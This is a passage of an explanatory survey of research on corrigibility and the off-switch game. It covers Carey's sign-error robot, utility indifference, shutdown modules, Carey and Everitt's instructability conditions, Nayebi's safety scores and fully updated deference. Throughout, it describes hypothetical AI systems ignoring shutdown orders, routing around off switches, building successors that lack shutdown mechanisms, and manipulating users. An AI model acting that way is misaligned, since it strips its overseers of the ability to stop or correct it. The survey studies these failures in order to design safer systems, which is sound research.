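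### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. They compare the real H with R's model of her using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

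R's inference can go badly wrong when H has a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a human who differs from the model as little as they like, but for whom the squared error in the reward weights R infers is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the human's behaviour only at the exact actions R observed, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

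The good case requires H's choices to respond smoothly to what she wants. Roughly, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never leads her to choose vanilla. Then the expected squared error in R's weights is at most (2/c) times the average divergence, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people lead to better guarantees. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game. They also found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

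This is encouraging for robots that learn preferences, but less so for an off switch. The bound covers R's weights but not its actions, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments a small error in the weights causes a large loss. If H's reasons for and against shutting R down are closely balanced, a small error is enough to make R refuse.

### Options H did not have

R can also misread H because it is wrong about what else she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

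Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. Each simulated person chose the best route from her own set of options, but R interpreted it as a choice from a different set. Regret is the reward R loses by assuming the wrong set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

| Who has the best route available | Options R thinks H had | Mean regret |
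|---|---|---|
| Both H and R's imagined H | Only some of her real options | 0.04 |
| Both H and R's imagined H | All her real options and others | −0.04 |
| Both H and R's imagined H | Some of her real options and others | −0.001 |
| Only R's imagined H | All her real options and others | 0.228 |
| Only R's imagined H | Some of her real options and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference, but in the last row regret once reached 24.7. The worst cases arise when H has only bad options and picks the least bad, while R imagines only better alternatives. Her route is then longer and crosses more lava than any alternative R considers, so R concludes that she likes long routes and lava, when she wants the opposite.

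Freedman and colleagues suggest that R should assume a large set of options, which makes this last case less likely. Their sets were mostly random, so we can't infer from the averages how often real people would cause such errors. But in a separate test, the simulated person had the plausible habit of considering only routes that ended at the goal, and R's regret was 0.666.

If H picks something that R thought was impossible, R knows at once that its model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then return to a safe default. R gets no such clue when H doesn't press the off switch. Suppose R proposes to throw out the box of old papers while H is out of the house. R assumes that she saw the proposal and could have stopped it, so it takes her silence for permission. If the papers are letters, R also wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind losing letters.

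### Noticing that no explanation fits

A maximum-likelihood robot can safely get H's noise level wrong, but estimating it may still be useful as a warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have R estimate what H wants and how noisy she seems together. They fix the overall size of the weights, because the data determine only the ratio of the weights to the noise. If H then looks almost random under every θ, she probably cares about something that R's hypotheses leave out.

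They tested this with twelve people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee to a table. R's features were the efficiency of the movement and the distances to the table and a laptop. When the people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led R to infer the right goal with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which R had no feature for, R had low confidence in every explanation.

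But when the person started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from them also avoided the laptop. These movements led R to conclude with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that R can mistake a missing feature for a little noise, and that this becomes more likely as R considers more possible explanations. The extra features that make R more obedient can therefore also make it harder for R to notice that the right one is missing.

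In a further study, another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it while it worked. One version of the robot learned at full strength from every push, and the other learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. The second version had significantly lower regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was present.

The second version did better because it ignored corrections it couldn't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone might dismiss such corrections and continue its task, but that in other settings it could stop and ask. In Milli and colleagues' test, a robot that can't explain H's orders obeys them instead. Either response may be reasonable for the path of a coffee cup. But dismissing a shutdown order that R can't explain would defeat the purpose of the switch, because H may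 be ordering the shutdown for a reason that R's model leaves out.

If R stops to ask, it needs to know what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a case where someone shows a robot how to carry a cup and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

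The method measures how much each feature varies across her demonstrations and compares this with simulated movements that either optimise the feature or ignore it. R then identifies the features she probably neglected, tells her in plain language that it is unsure about, say, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. R gives more weight to the demonstrations in which she was attending to the feature when it combines the two sets. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, R recovered people's preferences better this way than by asking at random or not asking.

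Such a question gives R information that more of the same demonstrations wouldn't. R still assumes, though, that H's behaviour reflects what she wants once R has drawn her attention to a feature. R can also ask only about features already on its list, so in the heater example it could ask H about the price of electricity only if the list included it. Merker and colleagues assume that a designer or a language model supplies the list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which applies a similar idea to questions about which of two options a person prefers, also starts from a given set of candidate features.

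## How an error in the reward function defeats the shutdown command

Merker and colleagues' robot can ask H about the distance to a laptop because it knows it may have misjudged how much she cares about that distance. R has no reason to ask about an error that it treats as fact. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey puts such an error into the formula R uses to work out H's reward, then examines whether H can still switch R off and whether some obvious repairs help.

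### A robot with a sign error

Carey calls his model a supervision POMDP with imperfection. As in Milli and colleagues' version, R may refuse H's orders. The model consists of:

- a set of world states, some of which end the game, including one in which R is off
- a set of button states, the only states in which R can shut down
- a set of actions, including shutting down
- a set of possible values of θ, which only H knows
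- H's reward function, which depends on the state, the action and θ
- a rule for how actions change the state
- a probability distribution from which Nature draws both θ and R's own reward function

In the ordinary supervision POMDP, R doesn't know θ but does know how H's reward depends on it. Here R may be wrong about how the reward depends on θ, and it doesn't allow for that possibility. It otherwise reasons well, updating its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each order and then taking the action with the highest expected reward according to its own reward function. It assumes that H orders the best action in more than 99 per cent of cases and picks an action at random in the rest.

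All of Carey's games offer the same basic choice. A safe action is worth 1 and ends the game. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. R has this formula with probability 0.9 and a version with a sign error, 2 + 52θ, with probability 0.1.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value according to a faulty R | 2 | 54 |

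An R with the correct reward formula does what H orders. If she orders the risky action, R puts the chance that θ is 1 below 0.5 per cent, and it takes the action whenever that chance is below about 1.9 per cent. A faulty R takes the risky action whatever she orders, because its formula gives that action a higher reward than the safe one under both values of θ.

In the 5 per cent of cases where R is faulty and θ is 1, H loses 50. These cases lower the value of the game by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other 95 per cent can't make up for them. Even if H gives the best possible orders, the game is worth

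0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

A robot that always had the right formula would be worth 1.5, but a one-in-ten chance of a sign error is enough to make H better off with no robot.

Carey next adds a shutdown button. The risky action takes two steps, and the state between them becomes a button state, where H can order R to shut down for a payoff of zero. A faulty R expects to gain at least 2 by continuing, so it ignores the order. Under R's formula, shutting down isn't the best action for any value of θ, so this is an order that Milli and colleagues showed an IRL robot can never follow. R treats it as one of H's rare mistakes, and the game is still worth −1.05.

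This R is far from certain about what H wants. It thinks the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 54 to her, so its belief has a standard deviation of 26, compared with 12 for the box of old papers. But R has a reason to defer only if it thinks an action might harm her, and both of these values are positive. If R thought H never made mistakes, Δ would be zero. Because R thinks she sometimes does, Δ is −28 times the probability that she stops the action by mistake, where 28 is the average of 2 and 54.

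### A prior that excludes the truth

Carey notes that a trivial change to his games shows the same failure with a wrong prior. Suppose R always has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, but there is a 0.1 probability that its designer has given it a prior in which θ is certain to be 0. With that prior, R values the risky action at 2. When H orders the safe action or a shutdown, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that θ is 1, but those odds are zero and so stay at zero. R ignores every order, as it does with the sign error, and the game is again worth −1.05.

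R ignores a shutdown command only if its prior almost completely excludes the truth. Suppose R gives θ = 1 a probability of one in a million and believes that H orders at random 1 per cent of the time. When H orders the safe action, the odds that θ = 1 rise by a factor of 199, but they are still so low that R starts the risky action. When she then orders a shutdown, the odds rise by a further factor of 298, bringing the probability to about 5.6 per cent. Continuing has an expected value of −0.9, so R shuts down.

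A sign error is harder to correct because the faulty formula doesn't give the true value, −50, for either θ = 0 or θ = 1. No number of orders can therefore teach R that the risky action is dangerous. If R also allowed for θ = −1, the formula would give −50 for that θ, and R could learn the right behaviour despite the wrong sign. This fits Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few. Still, a designer who knew that R needed θ = −1 would presumably have corrected the sign instead.

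### Hard-coded obedience and ways around it

A faulty R won't choose to shut down, so Carey hard-codes it to shut down whenever H gives the order in a button state, whatever R believes. R knows about this rule and makes its other decisions as before.

H can now order the safe action and, if R reaches the button state anyway, order a shutdown. A correct R takes the safe action, worth 1. A faulty R ignores the first order but has to follow the second, for a payoff of zero. The game is then worth 0.9. Because H knows θ, she can do better by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and letting it finish, which is worth 2 to her even if R is faulty. This raises the game's value to 1.45, only 0.05 less than with a robot that never had the sign error.

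Hard-coding works here because R can't reach the payoff from the risky action without passing through the button state. In Carey's next game, a third action lets R bypass that state, and a faulty R takes it. This R believes that H would press the button only by mistake, with a probability of less than 0.25 per cent. If the bypass carries no penalty, R expects to gain slightly by avoiding that small chance of losing 28. As a result, the value of the game is −1.05 again.

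If R has the right formula, it would rather pass the button, because H's order to take the risky action might have been a slip and the button gives her a second chance to prevent a loss of 50. R loses this incentive to keep the button within H's reach when its formula is wrong.

A faulty R would give up less than 0.07 to avoid the button, so H could keep it on the right path by adding a small penalty to the detour. But that figure is low because R believes H does not intend to stop it. If R expected a shutdown half the time, it would give up as much as 14.

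#### Paying R to shut down

Carey considers two ways to change R's reward so that it has no reason to avoid the button. The simpler one is to reward R for shutting down. In the published version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, R receives 100 for a shutdown, while H still gets nothing. A faulty R now shuts down, but so does a correct one, because 100 is more than it could earn in any other way. This makes R perfectly safe but reduces the value of the game to zero.

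A smaller reward for shutdown doesn't solve the problem. A correct R can get at most 2 by working, so it will switch itself off if the reward is more than 2. But a reward below 2 still leaves a faulty R with a reason to avoid the button, because it expects to get at least 2 by carrying on. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to choose a utility for shutting down.

#### Compensating R for the loss

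The other change is utility indifference, which sets R's reward for shutting down equal to what R would expect to earn by carrying on. Carey starts with what he calls a very naive version, which compensates R for what it would have earned from the button state onwards. For a faulty R, that is 2 + 52θ. R then loses nothing if H shuts it down, so what it does depends on small differences elsewhere.

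If going around the button lowers R's reward by 0.01, R goes to the button and H can shut it down. The orders that worked with hard-coding alone work again, and the game is worth 0.9 to H. If going around the button raises R's reward by 0.01, R goes around it and the value falls to −1.05. A change of 0.02 in R's reward changes the value to H by almost 2. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since R might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

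A designer could instead compensate R for the reward it would have received by avoiding the button, including the extra 0.01. R would then be indifferent, which often leaves its choice undefined. If the designer broke these ties by making R defer, R would defer in every button state. Carey objects that this removes the point of giving R any autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a later variant called causal indifference. R plans for two cases, one in which H orders a shutdown and one in which she doesn't, as if it can't influence which one occurs. In the shutdown case, R receives a large penalty if it stays on, so a gain of 0.01 from going around the button would no longer be worthwhile. Unlike ordinary utility indifference, causal indifference also gives R a reason not to build successors that ignore shutdown orders.

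Neither kind of indifference gives R a reason to keep H properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, R earns more by manipulating H, who may then fail to request a shutdown she would have wanted. Under both kinds of indifference, R manipulates her and then obeys her. Her expected utility is −0.25, compared with zero if R had shut down.

#### Which criterion fails

Alongside their broad description of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues drew up a narrower list of the incentives that an agent with a shutdown button should have. Carey's games violate every item on it:

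| Game | What a faulty R does | Value to H | Criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| R may ignore the button | Carries on | −1.05 | R should want to shut down when H presses the button |
| R must obey the button | Shuts down when ordered | 0.9 or more | None |
| R can go around the button | Goes around it | −1.05 | R should have no reason to stop H pressing it, and should build only agents that obey it |
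| R earns 100 for shutting down | Shuts itself down | 0 | R should have no reason to press the button itself |
| R is indifferent, and the detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down when ordered | 0.9 or more | None in this case |
| R is indifferent, and the detour gains 0.01 | Goes around the button | −1.05 | R should have no reason to stop H pressing it, and should build only agents that obey it |

The table includes a criterion about other agents because a detour can represent more than a change of route. It could also represent R removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, or handing its work to a successor that never had them.

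### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

The off-switch theorem and Milli and colleagues' theorem about refusing orders still hold when R is faulty. But they describe averages over R's own belief, and those averages match what happens to H only if R has the right prior and the right formula.

With the sign error, R calculates that refusing H's shutdown order leaves her 28 better off on average. If she gives that order only when θ is 1, every refusal actually leaves her 50 worse off. More orders wouldn't close this gap, because R's belief can't converge on the truth.

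Carey concludes that designers can rely on the theorems only if R is uncertain about everything that could matter. That is too much to compute, so a real R would use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and let R learn the right things in every future situation where its goals might differ from H's. He writes that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can achieve all of this.

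### A small module that works when the rest fails

Some part of R has to work for a button to have any effect, and Carey wants that part to be as small as possible. He proposes a shutdown module that is simple enough for designers to verify rigorously. It would watch for a shutdown command and override everything else. The rest of the system would have to meet three conditions, even if its reward function, prior or set of actions contained serious errors:

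1. The module can override R's actions.
2. R has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. R has some small incentive to keep the module.

Carey did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the module as an additional line of defence that a system needs even if it learns its utility function from people.

Freedman and Gleave reply in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly". They consider misspecification a real problem, but note that it didn't lead researchers to abandon assistance games. They also concede that some methods are more fragile than others, and Carey's argument is about that difference. A verified module can also contain a bug, but its designers have far less to get right.

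His numbers give a rough measure of how much this matters. Without a button, H gains from having R only if the probability of a sign error is below about 5.9 per cent. Suppose that probability stays at 10 per cent, but R is hard-coded to obey and the shutdown mechanism fails with probability m whenever H needs it. The game is then worth 1.45 − 2.5m, so H gains from having R as long as the mechanism works more than 42 per cent of the time.

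This comparison assumes that R can't get around the switch. If it can, a faulty R will avoid even a perfect module. Designers can verify the code that shuts R down, but R's incentive to leave that code alone comes from its reward function and beliefs, which contain the errors. Conditions 2 and 3 are therefore much harder to meet than condition 1. Carey considers it quite feasible to describe a system in the assistance-game framework that meets all three, but he doesn't construct one. Rewarding R for shutting down removes its reason to avoid the module, but R then shuts itself down even when its formula is correct. With the naive form of indifference, R still avoids the module whenever that brings it even a tiny gain.

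In practice, H may not need a complete solution. Freedman and Gleave suggest in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that corrigibility may be better seen as a continuum, and that nearly corrigible behaviour might still prevent the worst catastrophes. The R that would accept a loss of only 0.07 to avoid its button is an example, provided that someone makes the loss from the detour larger than that.

### When an assistance-game agent shuts down as it should

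Carey and Everitt later set out conditions under which an assistance-game agent does shut down when it should. In their model, R first makes a decision that may influence H. H then requests a shutdown or doesn't, R decides how to respond, and the system shuts down or stays on. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that its user doesn't want to leave, or open a new window after she tries to close the chat.

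They call R shutdown aligned if it always shuts down when, given what H has observed, she would be better off with it off. Their Proposition 18 states that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned if:

1. By the time R responds to H, it knows exactly what she values.
2. R's decision determines whether the system shuts down.
3. H never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better for her.
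4. Apart from her values, R knows everything that H has observed.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an R that fails one of them may still shut down. But each rules out a realistic problem. Carey's faulty R doesn't know what H values and can't learn it. An R that has handed its work to other agents may be unable to stop them by shutting itself down. H may be timid, or she may be rational but lack a fact that R has, as in Garber and colleagues' file example, where the user stops code that would have worked. H may also have seen something that R hasn't.

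Proposition 18 also doesn't guarantee that R follows H's instructions. In the chatbot example, R can manipulate the user into saying the opposite of what she wants and then do the opposite of what she says. R shuts down in exactly the right cases, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Carey and Everitt define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

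- **Obedience:** R shuts down whenever H requests it, and so do any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** H requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with R off. R must not act in a way that prevents this.
- **Caution:** Shutting R down would not leave H with negative expected utility. R can't protect itself by making itself indispensable.

An R with all three properties is provably never worse for H, on average, than a neutral outcome worth zero. Obedience and vigilance are also exactly what H needs to stay in control if her wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

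A shutdown-aligned R obeys the requests H actually makes if it meets further conditions, one of which is that it remains uncertain whether shutting down would be better for her. If R can never rule this out, it can be sure to shut down when it should only by keeping her vigilant and doing as she asks. This result is hard to combine with Proposition 18, because an R that knows H's values and everything she has seen has no such uncertainty. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that both sets of assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

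In another example, a wrong belief leads R to manipulate H. H wants one of three things, and R can ask her honestly or distort her answer first. The distortion brings R a small extra benefit, and R thinks it can work out her real answer by reversing the effect. If R is honest and does what she says, her expected utility is 2/3. If R distorts her answer and is right about the effect, her expected utility is slightly higher. But if R is wrong about the effect, it reverses the distortion incorrectly and her expected utility is −2/3.

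Carey and Everitt propose to guarantee instructability by having R maximise some reward only by means that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. R would then be instructable by definition, since these three properties define instructability. But vigilance and caution both refer to H's true utility function. If designers could write that function down correctly, R could simply maximise it, and if they made a sign error, the constraints would contain the same error. Carey and Everitt suggest that designers might approximate vigilance by having AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of H, and caution by penalising R for large or irreversible effects.

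### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a design in which R's safety objectives don't depend on H's utility function. R scores what happens on five separate scales:

1. **Deference:** +1 if R waits for H's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** zero if the switch is as likely to work as it was before, and less than zero if R has changed this.
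3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything R tells H is true, and −1 if not.
4. **Low impact:** zero if R hasn't changed how well a range of other goals could be achieved, and as low as −1 if it has.
5. **Task:** the reward for whatever R is meant to do, between −B and B.

R maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. Deference has the largest weight and the task the smallest, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that R can't make up for acting without approval, lying or having an unnecessary impact by doing better on scores with smaller weights.

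Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with messages from R to H added, this R's best policy is always to wait for H, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize its impact. Within those limits, R does the task as well as it can. The proof assumes nothing about the task reward except that it is bounded.

In Carey's sign-error example, the correct and faulty formulas both give values between −54 and 54, so let B be 54. Weights of 230, 150, 120, 110 and 1 meet the theorem's requirements if R loses the full point for any breach of the low-impact rule. By waiting instead of acting, R gains 2 × 230 = 460 on deference. At worst, it loses 2 × 120 on truthfulness, 110 on low impact and 2 × 54 on the task, for a total of 458. R therefore waits for H even if its task reward has the wrong sign, and once it waits, the rules of the game put her decision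 into effect.

R also waits no matter how unreliable or badly informed H is. In the original game, R defers because it expects her answer to improve the outcome, but here it gets a point for waiting whatever she says. This makes deference more robust, but R then asks permission for every action, even when H is the toddler in the self-driving car. Carey's objection to breaking ties in H's favour applies here too, because a robot that needs approval for everything has little autonomy.

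Such a robot isn't necessarily good for H. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2 to H when switching R off is worth −1. If H approves everything, R waits, receives permission and takes the harmful action. The proof that R benefits H therefore assumes vigilance and caution, as defined by Carey and Everitt. In their framework, R has to ensure that H is vigilant, whereas Nayebi's R only has to tell H the truth.

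#### Several rounds and altered robots

When the game has several rounds, R might gain by skipping H's approval once if this brought it enough reward later. Nayebi rules this out by requiring the penalty for each kind of violation to exceed anything R could gain in later rounds. According to the paper, suitable weights exist if the discount factor is below a third, meaning that R values a reward one round away at less than a third of the same reward now. But the discount factor actually has to be below 1/11, because the penalty for excessive impact must outweigh all later rewards, including those for deference and truthfulness, which have larger weights. If the discount factor is higher, the proof relies on clipping the rewards.

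The multi-round guarantee that R benefits H is weaker still. It is useful only if every round without a violation is worth at least B, which is the most any round can be worth.

This design also requires every agent that R creates to inherit the same five scales. An attacker might change the scales, and Nayebi proves that no program could determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Anyone could write an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if some other program eventually stops, so the checker would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, however. Designers can also still verify one small module of the kind Carey proposes, because they can choose one that is easy to check.

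#### Errors in the safety scores

A real R would have to learn these scores from data, and it would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability that R acts without approval, lies or has an unnecessary impact in a single round by

(e + 4m)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

In this formula, e is how far R's policy falls short of the best one, and m is the largest error in its learned total score. The subscripted Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and low impact outscore their alternatives, not the incentive to defer. In the example above, waiting's margin is only 460 − 458 = 2, so m would have to be well below one for the bound to be useful. Larger weights on the safety scales would widen the margin.

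The abstract describes m as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation. The difference matters for a shutdown command because R could have a tiny average error and still get the sign wrong in a rare situation, and an emergency shutdown is likely to be rare in its training data.

If the sign error is in the deference score, R loses points for waiting and gains them for acting without approval. The bound then exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Nayebi's design, like Carey's module, therefore still depends on some part of R being right, and that part is smaller than H's whole reward function but larger than a switch. Nayebi suggests that existing language models could supply the scores, for example by using the probability of a stop token to measure deference and a fact-checking system to measure truthfulness, but doesn't test whether such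 scores would be accurate enough for the theorem to apply. Nayebi also says the truthfulness and low-impact measures still need to be extended from short chats to agents that use tools for hours at a time.

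## What remains of deference when the robot has little left to learn

Nayebi's robot scores a point for waiting for approval, so it waits however much it has learned. In the off-switch game, R defers only because H knows something it doesn't, so its reason to defer shrinks as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. R can refuse to let H switch it off, learn what it can about her preferences, and then act on its final estimate whether or not she agrees. If R can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

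*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the argument with an example. R thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and that each is equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off, leaving two theories: red paperclips and yellow staples. If R makes one of these, or splits production between them, it expects half of the best possible result. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves, which R prefers as long as they achieve more than half of what R could have achieved. If a million theories remained instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of that.

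The argument so far favors deferring, but R can also stay on, ask which product people want, and make it. If R is more capable than they are, this is better than shutting down under either theory. Deferring looked good only because R was uncertain, and R can remove that uncertainty by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this could happen in their model if R had a source of information other than H's use of the switch.

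### How quickly a learning robot stops deferring

Return to the box of old papers, where throwing it out is worth +10 to H if the papers are clutter and −20 if they are letters. When R was 80 per cent sure of clutter, H had to be right more than two thirds of the time for R to defer to her. As R becomes surer, she has to be more accurate:

| R's confidence that the papers are clutter | Accuracy H needs | Δ if H is never wrong | Δ if H is right 90% of the time |
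|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 1 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.2 | −0.81 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.02 | −0.98 |

The rule is simpler in odds. Because losing letters is twice as bad as clearing clutter is good, R should defer only if the odds that H is right are more than half the odds that the papers are clutter. When R's odds are 4 to 1, hers must be better than 2 to 1, and when R's are 99 to 1, hers must be better than 49.5 to 1. Each time R's odds grow tenfold, H has to make roughly a tenth as many mistakes. R's learning doesn't make H more accurate, so an R that keeps learning eventually stops deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that obedience fell over a long series of orders, and the cause was the same.

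R can reach this point by asking H. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time, and she tells R to clear out the box. R's odds that the box is clutter rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, and she would now need to be right 95 per cent of the time for R to let her decide again. If she changes her mind, R throws the box out anyway. That may be sensible if she is wavering, but it is a bad mistake if she has remembered where she put the letters. R can make this mistake because its calculation assumes that her second answer is no better informed than her first.

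R could also look in the box. Suppose it can tell clutter from letters 95 per cent of the time. If the papers look like clutter, R becomes 98.7 per cent sure that they are, and it defers to H only if she is right at least 97 per cent of the time. If they look like letters, R switches itself off unless she is right more than 90.5 per cent of the time. R therefore doesn't defer in either case to an H who is right 90 per cent of the time.

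If H never makes a mistake, R gains nothing by looking. Deferring to her is already worth 8, which is what R would get if it knew for certain what was in the box. The problem arises in this game only if H is fallible or R is wrong about her.

### A correct model and a wrong one

Suppose R is 99 per cent sure that a box contains clutter, and its confidence is justified: of every 1,000 such boxes, 990 contain clutter. If R throws them all out, H gains 9,900 and loses 200, for a total of 9,700. If R defers to an H who is right 90 per cent of the time, she clears 891 boxes of clutter and loses one box of letters, for a total of 8,890. Overriding her therefore leaves her 810 better off, even though she loses ten boxes of letters instead of one.

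Now suppose R is just as sure but half of the boxes contain letters. Throwing them all out is worth −5,000, while deferring would have been worth 3,500. R does the same calculation in both cases and expects most of H's objections to be mistakes.

R's override can help her even if its estimate is slightly off. At this level of human accuracy, throwing out every box is better than deferring if more than 94.7 per cent of them contain clutter. R's estimate of 99 per cent could therefore be four percentage points too high without harming her on balance.

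Larger errors can persist despite a great deal of evidence. In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it may decide that she has a bias against admitting to such a plain taste. To use invented figures, suppose R believes that 99 per cent of vanilla lovers would ask for chocolate, compared with 90 per cent of chocolate lovers. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds that she prefers vanilla by 1.1, and fifty requests multiply them by more than 100. Her requests can therefore convince R that she prefers vanilla, even if it was initially open to her preferring chocolate.

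### Repairing the game

In one example from Freedman and Gleave's post, the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds. R can take action a, worth −1 to H, or action b, worth +1. R proposes a in the first round, and H tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, R would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for now and propose b next.

R has ignored a shutdown order, which is incorrigible by any ordinary standard, but H gains up to 99 as a result. She wanted to reject a and could only do so by ordering a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave's remedy is a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves R on. A rational H says "wait" if R has something better to offer. R can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so it has no reason to stay on.

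This works only if H rarely confuses the two answers. Suppose b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and H gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After she orders a shutdown, b still has a 10 per cent chance of being good. R could stay on, propose b, and continue only if she allows it the first time. If she judges b with the same 90 per cent accuracy each time R proposes it, this plan is worth about 7, while shutting down is worth zero. Her mistakes matter more in a long game because R loses more by obeying a wrong order.

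Freedman and Gleave expect H to make more mistakes as R's plans get longer and harder to assess. They suggest that she could approve only plans in which R checks each small step with her, but she would then have to answer a question in every round. Their example is a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. If answering takes any effort, the best R will sometimes act without asking, though it may still stop when told to. They note that their incorrigible robots mostly wait or gather information after an order to shut down, and are unlikely to carry out the plan H rejected.

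A reader replied that the post should have focused on misspecification instead of irrationality. The reader argued that R can cope with an irrational H as long as it knows exactly how she errs and its prior allows for her real values. Full updating causes trouble when R's model of her errors or its prior is wrong. The boxes example supports this, since H made the same number of mistakes in both versions and whether overriding her was good for her depended only on R's model.

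The reader also doubted that small steps are easier to judge. Someone asked to approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet would understand every question but not know what the message did. One of the post's two authors agreed that misspecification was severe and thought it impossible to eliminate without simulating a human mind. That author preferred systems that are robust to errors in their model of people, perhaps by using several such models at once.

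### Keeping R uncertain on purpose

If R stops deferring once it is confident, a designer might make it less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens R's incentive to defer but, past a certain point, lowers the value H gets. That value falls more steeply when R has more actions to choose from.

The number of actions matters because H can veto a bad proposal but can't use the veto to tell R what to propose instead. Suppose H wants one of two jobs done, which is worth 10 to her, and always stops R from doing the other. Market research shows that 60 per cent of customers want the first job. R also gets a noisy observation of what H wants, which is right 90 per cent of the time, so if R follows the observation, H gets 9 on average. If the designer makes R treat the observation as little better than chance, R relies on the market research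 and always proposes the first job, which gives H 6 on average. With ten jobs, of which the most popular is wanted by 15 per cent of customers, the same change reduces H's average from 9 to 1.5. H is never harmed, because she stops R from doing the wrong job, but R usually ends up doing nothing.

Extra uncertainty looks more attractive if the designer distrusts R's confidence. Suppose the designer caps it at 80 per cent in the box example, so that R defers to an H who is right 90 per cent of the time. If R would otherwise have been 99 per cent sure, with good reason, the cap loses her 0.81 per box. If R would have been just as sure but only half the boxes contain clutter, the cap saves her 8.5 per box. The cap is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the second case is more than 8.7 per cent.

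But a designer who thinks the chance is that high should put the overall probability of clutter below 94.7 per cent, and an R that shared this belief would defer without a cap. The cap only makes up for doubt that R should already have had. So the off-switch paper is right that R should be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, if that evidence includes the designer's reasons to distrust R's model. A cap could still help against errors that the designer can't describe well enough to put into the model, though it then makes H worse off whenever R's confidence is justified.

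A designer who instead tries to leave R with a question about H's values that it can never answer runs into a conflict. H's decisions depend on what she wants, which gives R a reason to defer to her but also lets it learn from them. If R could learn nothing from her decisions, it would have no reason to defer, and it would average over the remaining possibilities and act.

Uncertainty about facts can last longer than uncertainty about H's values. If H packed every box herself and R can't look inside, R could know her values perfectly and still gain by asking about the next box. But this depends on her knowing things R can't find out for itself, which becomes less likely as R becomes more capable.

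### Russell's defence

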